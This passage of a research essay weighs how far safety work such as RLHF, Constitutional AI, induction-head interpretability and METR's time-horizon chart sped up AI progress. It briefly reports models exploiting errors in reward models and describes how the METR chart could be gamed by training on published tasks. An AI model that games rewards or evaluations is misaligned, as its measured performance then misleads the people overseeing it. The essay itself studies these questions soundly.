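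They then trained only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight. Each failure earned a reward of $-1$, so the model could learn from failures alone. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Even after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost more problems than it gained. A falling pass@256 is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes an emerging middle view that new abilities may appear mainly on problems at the edge of what the base model can do.

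Even if it has no new abilities, a model that gets the answer right on the first attempt is worth much more to a customer than one that needs up to 256 attempts.

### Imitation learning on reasoning tasks

Imitation learning did badly in the best-known comparison. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Meta model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A second task was to follow directions through a city, given as compass points in training and as "left" and "right" in the test.

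Reinforcement learning raised success under the new card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation learning lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation learning lowered it to 1.3%. The imitation-trained model had apparently learned to answer in compass points whatever the instructions were. Chu and colleagues still had to use imitation learning first, to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning.

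Later researchers thought the comparison was unfair to imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the demonstrations in this experiment contained no long chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning also usually trains on more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation learning with one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem.

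When Hou's team matched the total number of solutions, at about 138,000, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, but including them still helped, perhaps because many of the steps were right. The best mixture of sources did better than reinforcement learning.

That is strong evidence that imitation can work as a training method, but the best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The other 10% came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model that had learned from larger reasoning models. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have had neither source.

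### Why a good copy is poor evidence

DeepSeek's distillation results have the same limitation. Guo and colleagues used 800,000 samples produced with R1 to train smaller models by imitation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%. When they gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47.0%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

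In 2025, a company could therefore get a better small model for less money by training it on R1's outputs than by repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on it. But as with assistants distilled from ChatGPT, the quality of the copies doesn't show that the original was unnecessary, because they were trained on solutions that R1 had already produced.

The dependence can be less obvious than in distillation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a small base model with its trained version, which would choose a different token at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choices at those positions gave the base model 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems, but the method needs the trained model at every token. Making the base model begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement, and a developer might have found an opening like that by trial and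 error.

The closest substitute that doesn't need an existing reasoning model is self-training. A program, instead of human raters, scores a model's samples, the model is trained on the highly rated ones, and the process repeats for several rounds. The STaR method did this in 2022. Each round is a simple form of reinforcement learning, so developers who improved self-training step by step might have developed something like GRPO without thinking of it as related to RLHF.

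The closest substitute has therefore changed over time:

| Date | Alternative to reinforcement learning for reasoning | Needs an existing reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Self-training on correct solutions | No |
| Early 2025 | Imitation of R1's solutions | Yes |
| 2026 | Imitation with as much data as reinforcement learning uses, or cheaper forms of distillation | Yes, in the published tests |

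We need the first row to estimate what the first reasoning models added. A fair experiment would give self-training and GRPO the same base model, problems and computing budget, and let neither use text from a reasoning model. The comparisons by Hou's team and DeepSeek did not meet these conditions.

### What reasoning models took from RLHF

GRPO is a variant of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward partway through an answer. GRPO saves memory by instead using the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek also kept RLHF's penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, though it replaced that version with a newer one every 400 steps.

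The choice of algorithm may not have mattered much. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and simpler methods based on research from 1992. With each one, the trained model's accuracy in one attempt was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points lower than the base model's in 256 attempts. Without OpenAI's experience with PPO, a developer could probably have used a simpler algorithm with little loss in performance.

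Software is better evidence that reasoning models benefited from RLHF. Both Yue's and Hou's teams used VeRL, a program introduced in 2024 as a framework for RLHF. Such software has to generate huge numbers of answers, score them and update the model, often on many chips at once. RLHF gave engineers a reason to build it before anyone needed it for reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also credit better software and libraries for the growing number of projects that combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

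Reward models contributed less to reasoning. DeepSeek avoided them for mathematics and programming because models learn to exploit their errors. For general requests, it trained one on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. That round raised R1's score on the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6%, but its score on the AIME mathematics exam only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

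DeepSeek also tried reward models that score each step of a solution, an approach OpenAI had worked on. It abandoned them because steps were hard to define and check, and because the model would exploit these reward models too. Tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, also failed, since text has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek kept rewarding the final result, as game-playing systems had done long before RLHF. Test cases for code and the pass@$k$ measure came from research on code generation.

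Some of the people behind the earlier methods also worked on reasoning at OpenAI, but none did at DeepSeek. Schulman, who led the work on PPO, also co-wrote a 2021 OpenAI paper on training models to check solutions to mathematics problems. At DeepSeek, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced the checkable rewards for mathematics. Nobody who wrote the 2017 RLHF paper contributed to R1, although DeepSeek's researchers cited the paper.

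R1 may have benefited from RLHF in a less visible way. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and most of those answers would have come from RLHF-trained assistants. To rule out o1's influence, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-trained version. The Qwen base model can't have copied o1, but it could still have learned from ChatGPT's answers.

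### Reasoning models on time or late

If OpenAI's researchers had worked on something else from 2017 to 2020, reasoning models could plausibly still have arrived in late 2024. In that history, companies sell assistants trained by imitation, and others try self-training on mathematics and code. As base models improve, they solve more of the problems they attempt, and someone replaces repeated rounds of self-training with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's results support this history. R1-Zero needed no human ratings, and the main obstacle seems to have been weak base models, which better RLHF software in 2021 would not have fixed. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more made large gains.

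In one possible history without RLHF, reasoning models arrive late because too few people know how to run reinforcement learning on a large language model. Those who try lack suitable software and can't easily tell why their first attempts fail. DeepSeek found that a poor choice of the setting that limits the size of each update could weaken training or make it unstable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, published in 2025, reports that reinforcement learning often stalls on harder tasks unless it starts from good demonstrations. Without RLHF as an example, a team might have taken such a failure as a sign that the whole approach was wrong.

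The actual timing fits both histories. RLHF for language models was public by 2020 and widely known by 2022, but o1 came out only in September 2024. If software and experience had been the main obstacles, reasoning models might have come sooner. But the delay could also mean that researchers were slow to see what they could do with the tools they had, and would have been even slower without them.

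How late reasoning models would have arrived depends on how much RLHF work we remove. In the short estimate of the adoption delay, another group's RLHF comes into use in April 2023, 17 months before o1. That leaves enough time to build most of the software, so reasoning models probably arrive on time or a few weeks late. In the long estimate, which removes all RLHF work by safety-motivated researchers, the replacement comes into use in February 2025, after o1's actual release. Reasoning models then have to develop without RLHF, so a delay of several months is more plausible.

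Even a modest chance of a delay matters. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning for reasoning makes AI progress 20% faster, and that without early RLHF it would have arrived 26 weeks later. Then

$$L=0.2\times 26=5.2\text{ weeks}.$$

If the late history has a probability of 25%, the expected spillover is 1.3 weeks, or nine days. The middle estimate for RLHF's effect through ChatGPT was seven days, so the later effect could well be larger. The later effect should include only delays caused by missing methods and experience, because the ChatGPT estimate already counts the effect of less money for base models.

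Nine days may still be too high. R1-Zero's main training run took about 198 hours on 512 chips. If reasoning models had arrived half a year late, developers would have started with stronger base models and could have made up much of the delay within weeks of the first success.

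## The same steps for AI feedback, interpretability and capability evaluations

RLHF reached customers as part of the assistants they used. Other safety work influences AI development less directly. AI feedback can save a company labor, interpretability findings can suggest a better design, and capability evaluations can convince investors that progress is fast. The questions are the same as for RLHF: what people used the work for, what they would have used otherwise, who else would have done the work, and what followed.

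### A model's judgments in place of people's

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, researchers at Anthropic published a way to replace some of the human judgments in RLHF with a model's judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to refuse harmful requests without any human labels of which answers were harmful. For this part of the training, people supplied only 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

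The process starts with an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. For example, when a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app. The developers then prompt it to explain what is harmful about that answer and to rewrite it. The new answer calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Bai and colleagues collected four revisions for each of 182,831 provocative prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and trained a base model to imitate the revisions.

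Reinforcement learning follows, with a language model as the judge. The model trained on revisions writes two answers to a prompt, and the judge gives a probability $p$ that answer A is the less harmful one. With $\Delta=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$ for the difference between the two scores, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

If $p=1$, this is the ordinary loss for human comparisons. If $p=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$, so the reward model learns a moderate preference instead of pushing the scores further and further apart. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, and they got the best results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

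The method still relied on human feedback. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the assistant that wrote the revisions had been trained with RLHF. Without RLHF, Anthropic would have needed to start from a different model.

### Human labels, copied answers and rival projects

The closest substitute for AI labels was more human labels. Crowdworkers judged Anthropic's new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and only a little less helpful than the most helpful models. But the test favored the new method. When Anthropic collected the earlier human labels, it simply asked workers which answer was more harmful, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the test, it told workers to prefer answers that explained the refusal. New human labels collected under those instructions might have done just as well.

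In a cleaner comparison published in September 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarizer with human labels and another with AI labels. People preferred each to an imitation-trained summarizer about 70% of the time, and liked the two equally. This suggests AI labels reduce costs more than they improve quality.

The direct savings are small for a company that trains large language models. If a comparison takes a worker one minute at \$20 an hour, replacing 182,831 of them saves about 3,000 hours of work, or \$61,000. Getting labels sooner is probably worth more than the money saved. Bai and colleagues wanted to change the assistant's goals without collecting new human labels, and when early versions turned out too accusatory, they rewrote some of the principles. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and wait for the workers. Avoiding that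 wait speeds up development only if other work can't proceed without the labels.

Distillation was even cheaper for a company that could copy someone else's assistant. The first stage of Constitutional AI is also a kind of distillation, because a base model learns from an RLHF-trained model's revised answers. This stage alone produced a model that was less helpful than the RLHF-trained assistants. It was less harmful than the assistant trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for harm. Reinforcement learning produced the rest of the improvement. A company copying ChatGPT in 2023 would have copied many of OpenAI's refusals along with the answers, but OpenAI and Anthropic had nobody ahead of them to copy. AI feedback was therefore most useful to the leading companies.

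Several groups were working on similar ideas. In June 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published models that wrote criticisms of summaries to help people find flaws. DeepMind's Sparrow paired written rules with human judges. Both teams had safety motives. Ethan Perez, who worked on Constitutional AI, had also worked on the earlier method of training on criticisms in ordinary language, so that method isn't an independent case either.

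Two other projects are better evidence that the idea would have appeared without the safety community. Five days after *Constitutional AI*, a mostly academic team led by Yizhong Wang published Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 generated its own training examples from 175 human-written tasks. In February 2023, Minae Kwon and colleagues at Stanford and DeepMind described using GPT-3 to supply the reward for agents in simple negotiation games. Together, the two projects had most of the components of Constitutional AI, though neither used AI labels to build a harmless assistant.

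So many groups arrived at once because a model's judgments are worth training on only once it can judge answers well. Bai and colleagues found, on 438 pairs of answers, that larger models judged better, especially when they reasoned first, and were approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Nobody could have used this method with the models of 2019. Once the models were good enough, the idea was fairly easy to find, so a delay of more than a year seems unlikely. If the gap in usefulness was also small, the acceleration was probably a day or so, as in the earlier example with a 5% gap and a 26-week delay.

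AI judges became an ordinary part of training. DeepSeek credited the constitutional AI approach by name in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, and later used V3 as a judge in training R1. This is strong evidence that a competitor used the work, but weak evidence that the work sped up capabilities, because by 2024 DeepSeek could have got the idea from Google or several other groups.

### Induction heads and the design of H3

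Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and "Marie" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. They argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

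Transformers find such patterns with attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. A text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows only slightly faster than the text's length. But in 2022 they were still worse than transformers at modeling language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction-head task, the model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". They compared small versions of two existing state-space models against attention and against H3, their own design.

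| Task | Chance | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the text. They built H3 to do both. One component keeps the last few tokens, so that the layer can detect that "a" came just before "2". Another stores the "2" for the rest of the text. A multiplication then lets the stored value through only when the current token is "a".

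H3 also did better on real text, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, the better of the two older designs. H3 had therefore closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

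### Whether an older test would have served

Fu and colleagues took from Olsson's team the induction-head task and the argument that such tasks matter for language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* also sketches how attention solves associative recall, and *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, points out that Olsson's work inspired this sketch too. But Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task itself to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, which had nothing to do with AI safety. They also say linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that takes less compute, loosely inspired H3's form.

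The 2016 task could probably have led them to the same design, though it makes the problem look smaller. We can put both tests on one scale by measuring how far a model gets from chance to a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{100\%-\text{chance}}.$$

On associative recall, S4D gets 81% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and Gated State Spaces gets 71%. On the induction-head task, they get 32% and 2%. A researcher who had only associative recall, the older task, might have decided that state-space models were nearly good enough. But *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes H3 as motivated by the failures of Gated State Spaces on associative recall, and doesn't mention the induction-head task in that sentence. Fu and Dao worked on both H3 and Hyena, so this is close to a firsthand account.

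Developers could also have used a substitute that needed no new insight, keeping two ordinary attention layers and using state-space layers for the rest. With Gated State Spaces, this hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8, better than the transformer's 20.6 and close to the H3 hybrid's 19.6. The H3 layer therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer. The larger models that Fu and colleagues featured, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, were all hybrids. They compared the two kinds of hybrid at only one small size, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the closest substitute was nearly as good.

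Part of H3's later influence may be unrelated to interpretability. The same project produced FlashConv, which runs state-space models faster on graphics chips and builds on earlier work on efficient attention. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, calls FlashConv a direct predecessor of later hardware-aware software.

### Hyena and later models

Hyena generalized H3's design and removed attention entirely. Poli and colleagues describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and they write in their acknowledgments that their paper would not have been possible without that work. But people are often generous in acknowledgments, and we can't infer from these what the team would have done otherwise. The H3 and Hyena papers also share several authors, including Christopher Ré, who helped lead both projects, so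 they aren't independent cases.

At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its core operation ran 100 times faster than optimized attention. Poli and colleagues tested only language models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it was unclear whether these gains would hold for larger ones.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treated H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, but expected neither paper to make powerful AI arrive much sooner. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that, as far as the commenter knew, none of those advances had been used in state-of-the-art models.

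Models released since then make that harder to say. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, the best-known state-space model, in December 2023. They simplified H3's layer and again used an induction-head task as a test. In 2025 Nvidia released its Nemotron-H models, which use Mamba layers in place of most attention layers to run faster. So work on induction heads is connected, through H3 and Mamba, to models that a large company has released. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows whether their strongest models use anything similar, because the companies don't publish the designs.

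The counterfactual effect is smaller than that line suggests. Gu had been working on state-space models since before the induction-head paper, and Google researchers had already published Gated State Spaces. They wanted an alternative to attention that used less compute, and would have kept looking for one. Without the test, they might have taken some months longer to develop a design that became useful years later, and they could have made up the delay by then.

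Some recent uses of interpretability in training are more direct. In 2025 Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained a detector that uses a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations. Training a small addition to the model along with the detector also made the model more cautious about what it claimed, although they hadn't trained it to be. Researchers working with Anthropic used internal patterns linked to traits such as flattery to find training data likely to produce those traits, and to limit how much a model picked them up. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported in early 2026 that it had used detectors like Obeso's as a source of reward and roughly halved how often one open model invented facts.

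An assistant that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell, so these methods raise the same problem as RLHF. But the published results mostly come from small or medium-sized open models, and the closest substitute, ordinary reinforcement learning with a fact-checker, may do as well. We can't measure the performance gap until someone compares the two on equal budgets.

In the discussion of H3, one participant thought that general interpretability findings would mostly help capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more may add nothing, while one workable approach to an unsolved problem may help a great deal. H3 fits this reply fairly well, since a hybrid of older parts achieved almost as much. But a participant also warned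 that one very large success could outweigh many failures, and a few modest cases can't rule that out.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, grew out of an organization that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In March 2025 it published a chart that has become one of the most cited results in AI safety. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

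METR's researchers collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest takes a few seconds, such as picking out which file is likely to contain a password, and the longest take eight hours or more. They timed people on many of the tasks, estimated the rest, and fitted a curve to each model's successes. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

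$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\log_2(h/t)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As an invented example, a model with a horizon of one hour and $\beta=0.6$ would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that the chart has probably increased the danger from AI. It says the information is more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public, and that it draws money into the industry. Companies may also treat the chart as a target. Gordon Moore, who predicted in the 1960s that chips would improve at a steady rate, later called his law a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies invested to keep up with the curve. The essay concedes that governments also use the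 chart, and that they may be better aligned with the public than companies.

### What Sequoia wrote

The essay's main evidence about investment is a January 2026 article published by the venture capital firm Sequoia and credited on its site to Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. They do say that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is the performance of agents that work for long periods, and they cite METR for the rate of growth. But the essay overstates METR's role by calling its results the article's most solid basis for more investment.

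Sequoia's *2026* devotes one paragraph to METR. Grady and Huang mainly argue that coding agents had crossed a threshold in the preceding weeks, and list products in law, medicine and other fields that customers could already "hire". They thank ten people for comments on drafts, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Investors with contacts like these could learn how good the agents were without METR.

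What they took from METR was a growth rate. They predicted that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028, and they thought agents could then work reliably for about 30 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, 30 minutes in January 2026 becomes

$$0.5\times 2^{28/7}=8\text{ hours}$$

METR supplied the slope of their forecast, which gave a date 28 months later, in May 2028. Without that slope, they could have said only that agents were improving quickly, which is less memorable but might have been enough to prompt the same investments.

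Other evidence of an effect on investment is thin. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, suspected that the chart had influenced significant investment, partly because of a remark by an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* also quotes roon, who called the chart a "load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". That remark sounds like a joke, and if it is the same one shash42 relied on, the two sources provide only one piece of evidence.

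If a 1% rise in investment speeds up progress by 0.5%, bringing AI forward by one day takes a rise in investment of $1/(365\times0.5)\approx0.55\%$ for a year. At the 2025 level of \$582 billion in corporate investment, that is about \$3.2 billion. A famous chart could conceivably raise investment by that much, but one paragraph in an investor's article is no evidence that it did.

### Whether the chart set a target

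A METR employee, writing personally, had answered a similar complaint in an earlier discussion, when time horizons were only a couple of hours. They argued that companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were openly aiming for it, so the chart was mainly a way for the public to learn what the companies knew. If the chart's main effect were to direct investment, they said, companies would be asking METR how to make their models work for longer, customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and companies would be planning to reach a 16-hour horizon by some date. An employee of an AI laboratory added that ordinary users don't know or care about benchmarks, and that the laboratory's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's.

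Both have an interest in this conclusion, and company plans are usually secret, so their absence from public view proves little. But other evidence supports the conclusion. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein said that one of several reasons for choosing software tasks was that AI developers were already concentrating on them. The companies' goals influenced the measurement at least as much as the measurement influenced those goals.

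The dates also suggest that the chart didn't start the faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and links the change to spending on reinforcement learning. METR published the chart in March 2025, after the faster growth had begun, though the chart could still have helped sustain it.

The chart would make a poor target for engineers. One of the paper's main authors, in a later note for METR, warned against reading much into small differences. The estimated time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. A team that improved its model by 20% could not confirm the improvement from the chart. Moore's law was easier to plan around because chip companies and their suppliers had to prepare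 for the same generation of chips at the same time, and an agreed schedule helped them do so. An AI company doesn't need its competitors to reach a four-hour time horizon in the same month.

However, a company could train its models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, and that training on cybersecurity contests would probably raise a model's time horizon. If companies did this, the chart would do more to exaggerate progress than to speed it up.

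Laboratories had much of what they needed to measure long tasks themselves. As the METR author notes, any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and companies build many such tasks. OpenAI published its own test of paid software work, SWE-Lancer, a month before METR's paper. SWE-Lancer would not have replaced METR's chart for the public. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Rein said each earlier benchmark covered too narrow a range of difficulty to show a trend over many years. So the closest substitute for METR's chart was good for companies but much worse for outsiders, including those trying to prepare for the risks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, for example, a forecaster who had joined METR used its measurements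 to conclude that predictions made only a month earlier were too conservative.

Nobody knows how soon someone else would have drawn the chart. Timing people on hours of skilled work is expensive, and METR says it did as little of it as it could. No other group had published a comparable trend by March 2025, which suggests that without METR the chart would have appeared at least some months later. But the chart could have sped up AI much only if companies or investors depended on it, and that is the least supported step in the argument.

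### The four cases side by side

The ratings below are for the evidence behind each answer, so a strong rating can go with a small effect.

| Work | What people used it for | Closest substitute | Who else would have done it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Commercial assistants (strong) | Imitation learning, worse by an uncertain amount (moderate) | Other groups at OpenAI or elsewhere, within months or a few years (weak on dates) | More investment and perhaps earlier reasoning models (weak on size) |
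| AI feedback | Training assistants with fewer human labels (strong) | Fresh human labels, about as good but slower to collect (moderate) | Several groups, probably within a year (moderate) | AI judges at other companies (strong on use, weak on acceleration) |
| Induction heads | Tests that guided H3 and Hyena (strong) | A 2016 recall task, or older layers combined with attention (moderate) | Researchers already building state-space models (moderate) | Faster hybrid models (moderate), with unknown influence on the strongest ones (weak) |
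| Time horizons | Forecasts, public debate and an investor's growth rate (strong) | Companies' own tests and product experience (moderate) | No known duplicate by March 2025 (weak on dates) | Possibly more investment or a shared target (weak) |

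## Weighing the acceleration against the safety gained

If a project brings powerful AI a few days closer, the people who chose it have to ask whether the gain in safety was worth those days. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture quoted Christiano's defense of RLHF as an example of a dangerous argument. Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone deliberately sped up AI for the sake of alignment. A commenter who defended the quoted passages as his own, and so was almost certainly Christiano, replied that the critics needed numbers and offered a simple model.

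### Three numbers

The model compares the harm that safety research does by speeding up capabilities with the good it does for safety:

$$\frac{\text{harm from acceleration}}{\text{value of safety progress}}\approx A\times B\times C.$$

$A$ is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. Christiano guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. $B$ is how much their work advances capabilities, compared with what the same people would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. $C$ is how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for getting capabilities a month sooner. He guessed 10, because an earlier arrival takes a month away from safety research and from everything else people do to prepare.

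Take $A=10\%$. Over 100 months, safety researchers move their own field forward by 100 months. Their work also moves capabilities forward by one month as a side effect, compared with the 10 months they would have added if they had all worked on capabilities instead. That one month does as much harm as 10 months of safety progress does good, so it cancels 10% of what they achieved. Christiano thought many critics would put $B$ at about 1, or at 10 for good alignment work.

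| $B$ | Harm as a share of the safety gained, $A=1\%$ | Harm as a share of the safety gained, $A=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

In the top row, acceleration should have little influence on which projects researchers choose. Christiano guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting back every topic equally, because people would crowd into the remaining topics. In the bottom row, safety research as a whole at best does no good.

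His own final estimate was about 1%. He thought research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with products and newly trained people. $A$ could also be below 1%. *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* includes a 2023 estimate of about 300 technical alignment researchers and 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities, or 0.3%. But most of those 100,000 don't work on the most advanced models, and a count limited to the leading companies would give a larger share.

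### What $B$ was for RLHF

$B$ compares two counterfactual effects, so it already includes replaceability. If another group is about to publish the same method, a project has little effect on when capabilities arrive, and its $B$ is close to zero.

Suppose the 2017–2020 RLHF team made up 1% (an invented figure) of the researchers who mattered to language models. Christiano thought that 10% more capabilities researchers would make progress about 3% faster. At that rate, the team would have sped up progress by 0.3% if it had worked on capabilities directly, or a little over three days in three years. With a 20% performance gap, the short adoption delay gave an acceleration of about three days and the long one a little over two weeks, so $B$ is about 0.9 for the short delay and about 5 for the long one. If others would have finished the work before ChatGPT's launch, $B$ is zero, apart from any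 later spillovers.

RLHF's $B$ was therefore probably far above 10%, even though the acceleration was short. Christiano's figure can still be right as an average. If one safety project in 20 has a $B$ of 2 and the rest have a $B$ of 0, the average is 10%. Critics who think of RLHF and defenders who think of the whole field may disagree less than they think. An average of 10 is much harder to believe, because safety researchers would have to advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as they could on purpose.

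A researcher can also apply $C$ to a single project instead of using averages. At $C=10$, three days of acceleration require 30 days of safety progress to break even. Under the short estimate, researchers had the method up to 31 months early, so RLHF had to make safety research about 3% more productive over that time. If the acceleration was two weeks, the required gain would be 15%. A 3% gain is plausible, but 15% is doubtful because most of the follow-up work went badly with models of GPT-3's size. Christiano also thought $C$ had been much lower than 10 in earlier years, when few people were preparing for powerful AI. At $C=2$, three days of acceleration would require a gain of only 0.6%.

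### Safety relative to capabilities

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a stricter standard. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, because naive attempts at safety can backfire. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, so researchers can report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. But on that trend, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% at detecting anomalies, where guessing scores 50%. Closing the remaining gap would require methods that improve detection alone.

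Christiano debated this standard on a forum with someone who was apparently Hendrycks. Christiano said that companies avoid using AI when models are unreliable, so robustness research that works on real products makes those products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability. For example, making an image classifier resist deliberate attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. He granted that companies are more likely to deploy a safer system, but thought this sped up AI very little compared with direct work on capabilities.

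The size of RLHF's capabilities externality depends heavily on how capabilities are defined. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, so a test based on exams would find almost no externality. But Hendrycks counted helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions as general capabilities, and RLHF improved both a great deal. An exam-based test would also miss investment, through which ChatGPT probably had most of its effect.

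A ratio has another problem if researchers take it literally. A project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinite ratio, so it beats a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. Christiano preferred the second project. He proposed subtracting instead:

$$\text{value}=\text{safety progress}-X\times\text{acceleration}.$$

He defined units as discoveries that take similar amounts of labor. In the three-number model, the same labor moves the larger capabilities field only $A$ times as far, and each month there counts $C$ times as much, so $X=A\times C$, which is between 0.1 and 1. The second project is then worth at least 9, compared with 1 for the first.

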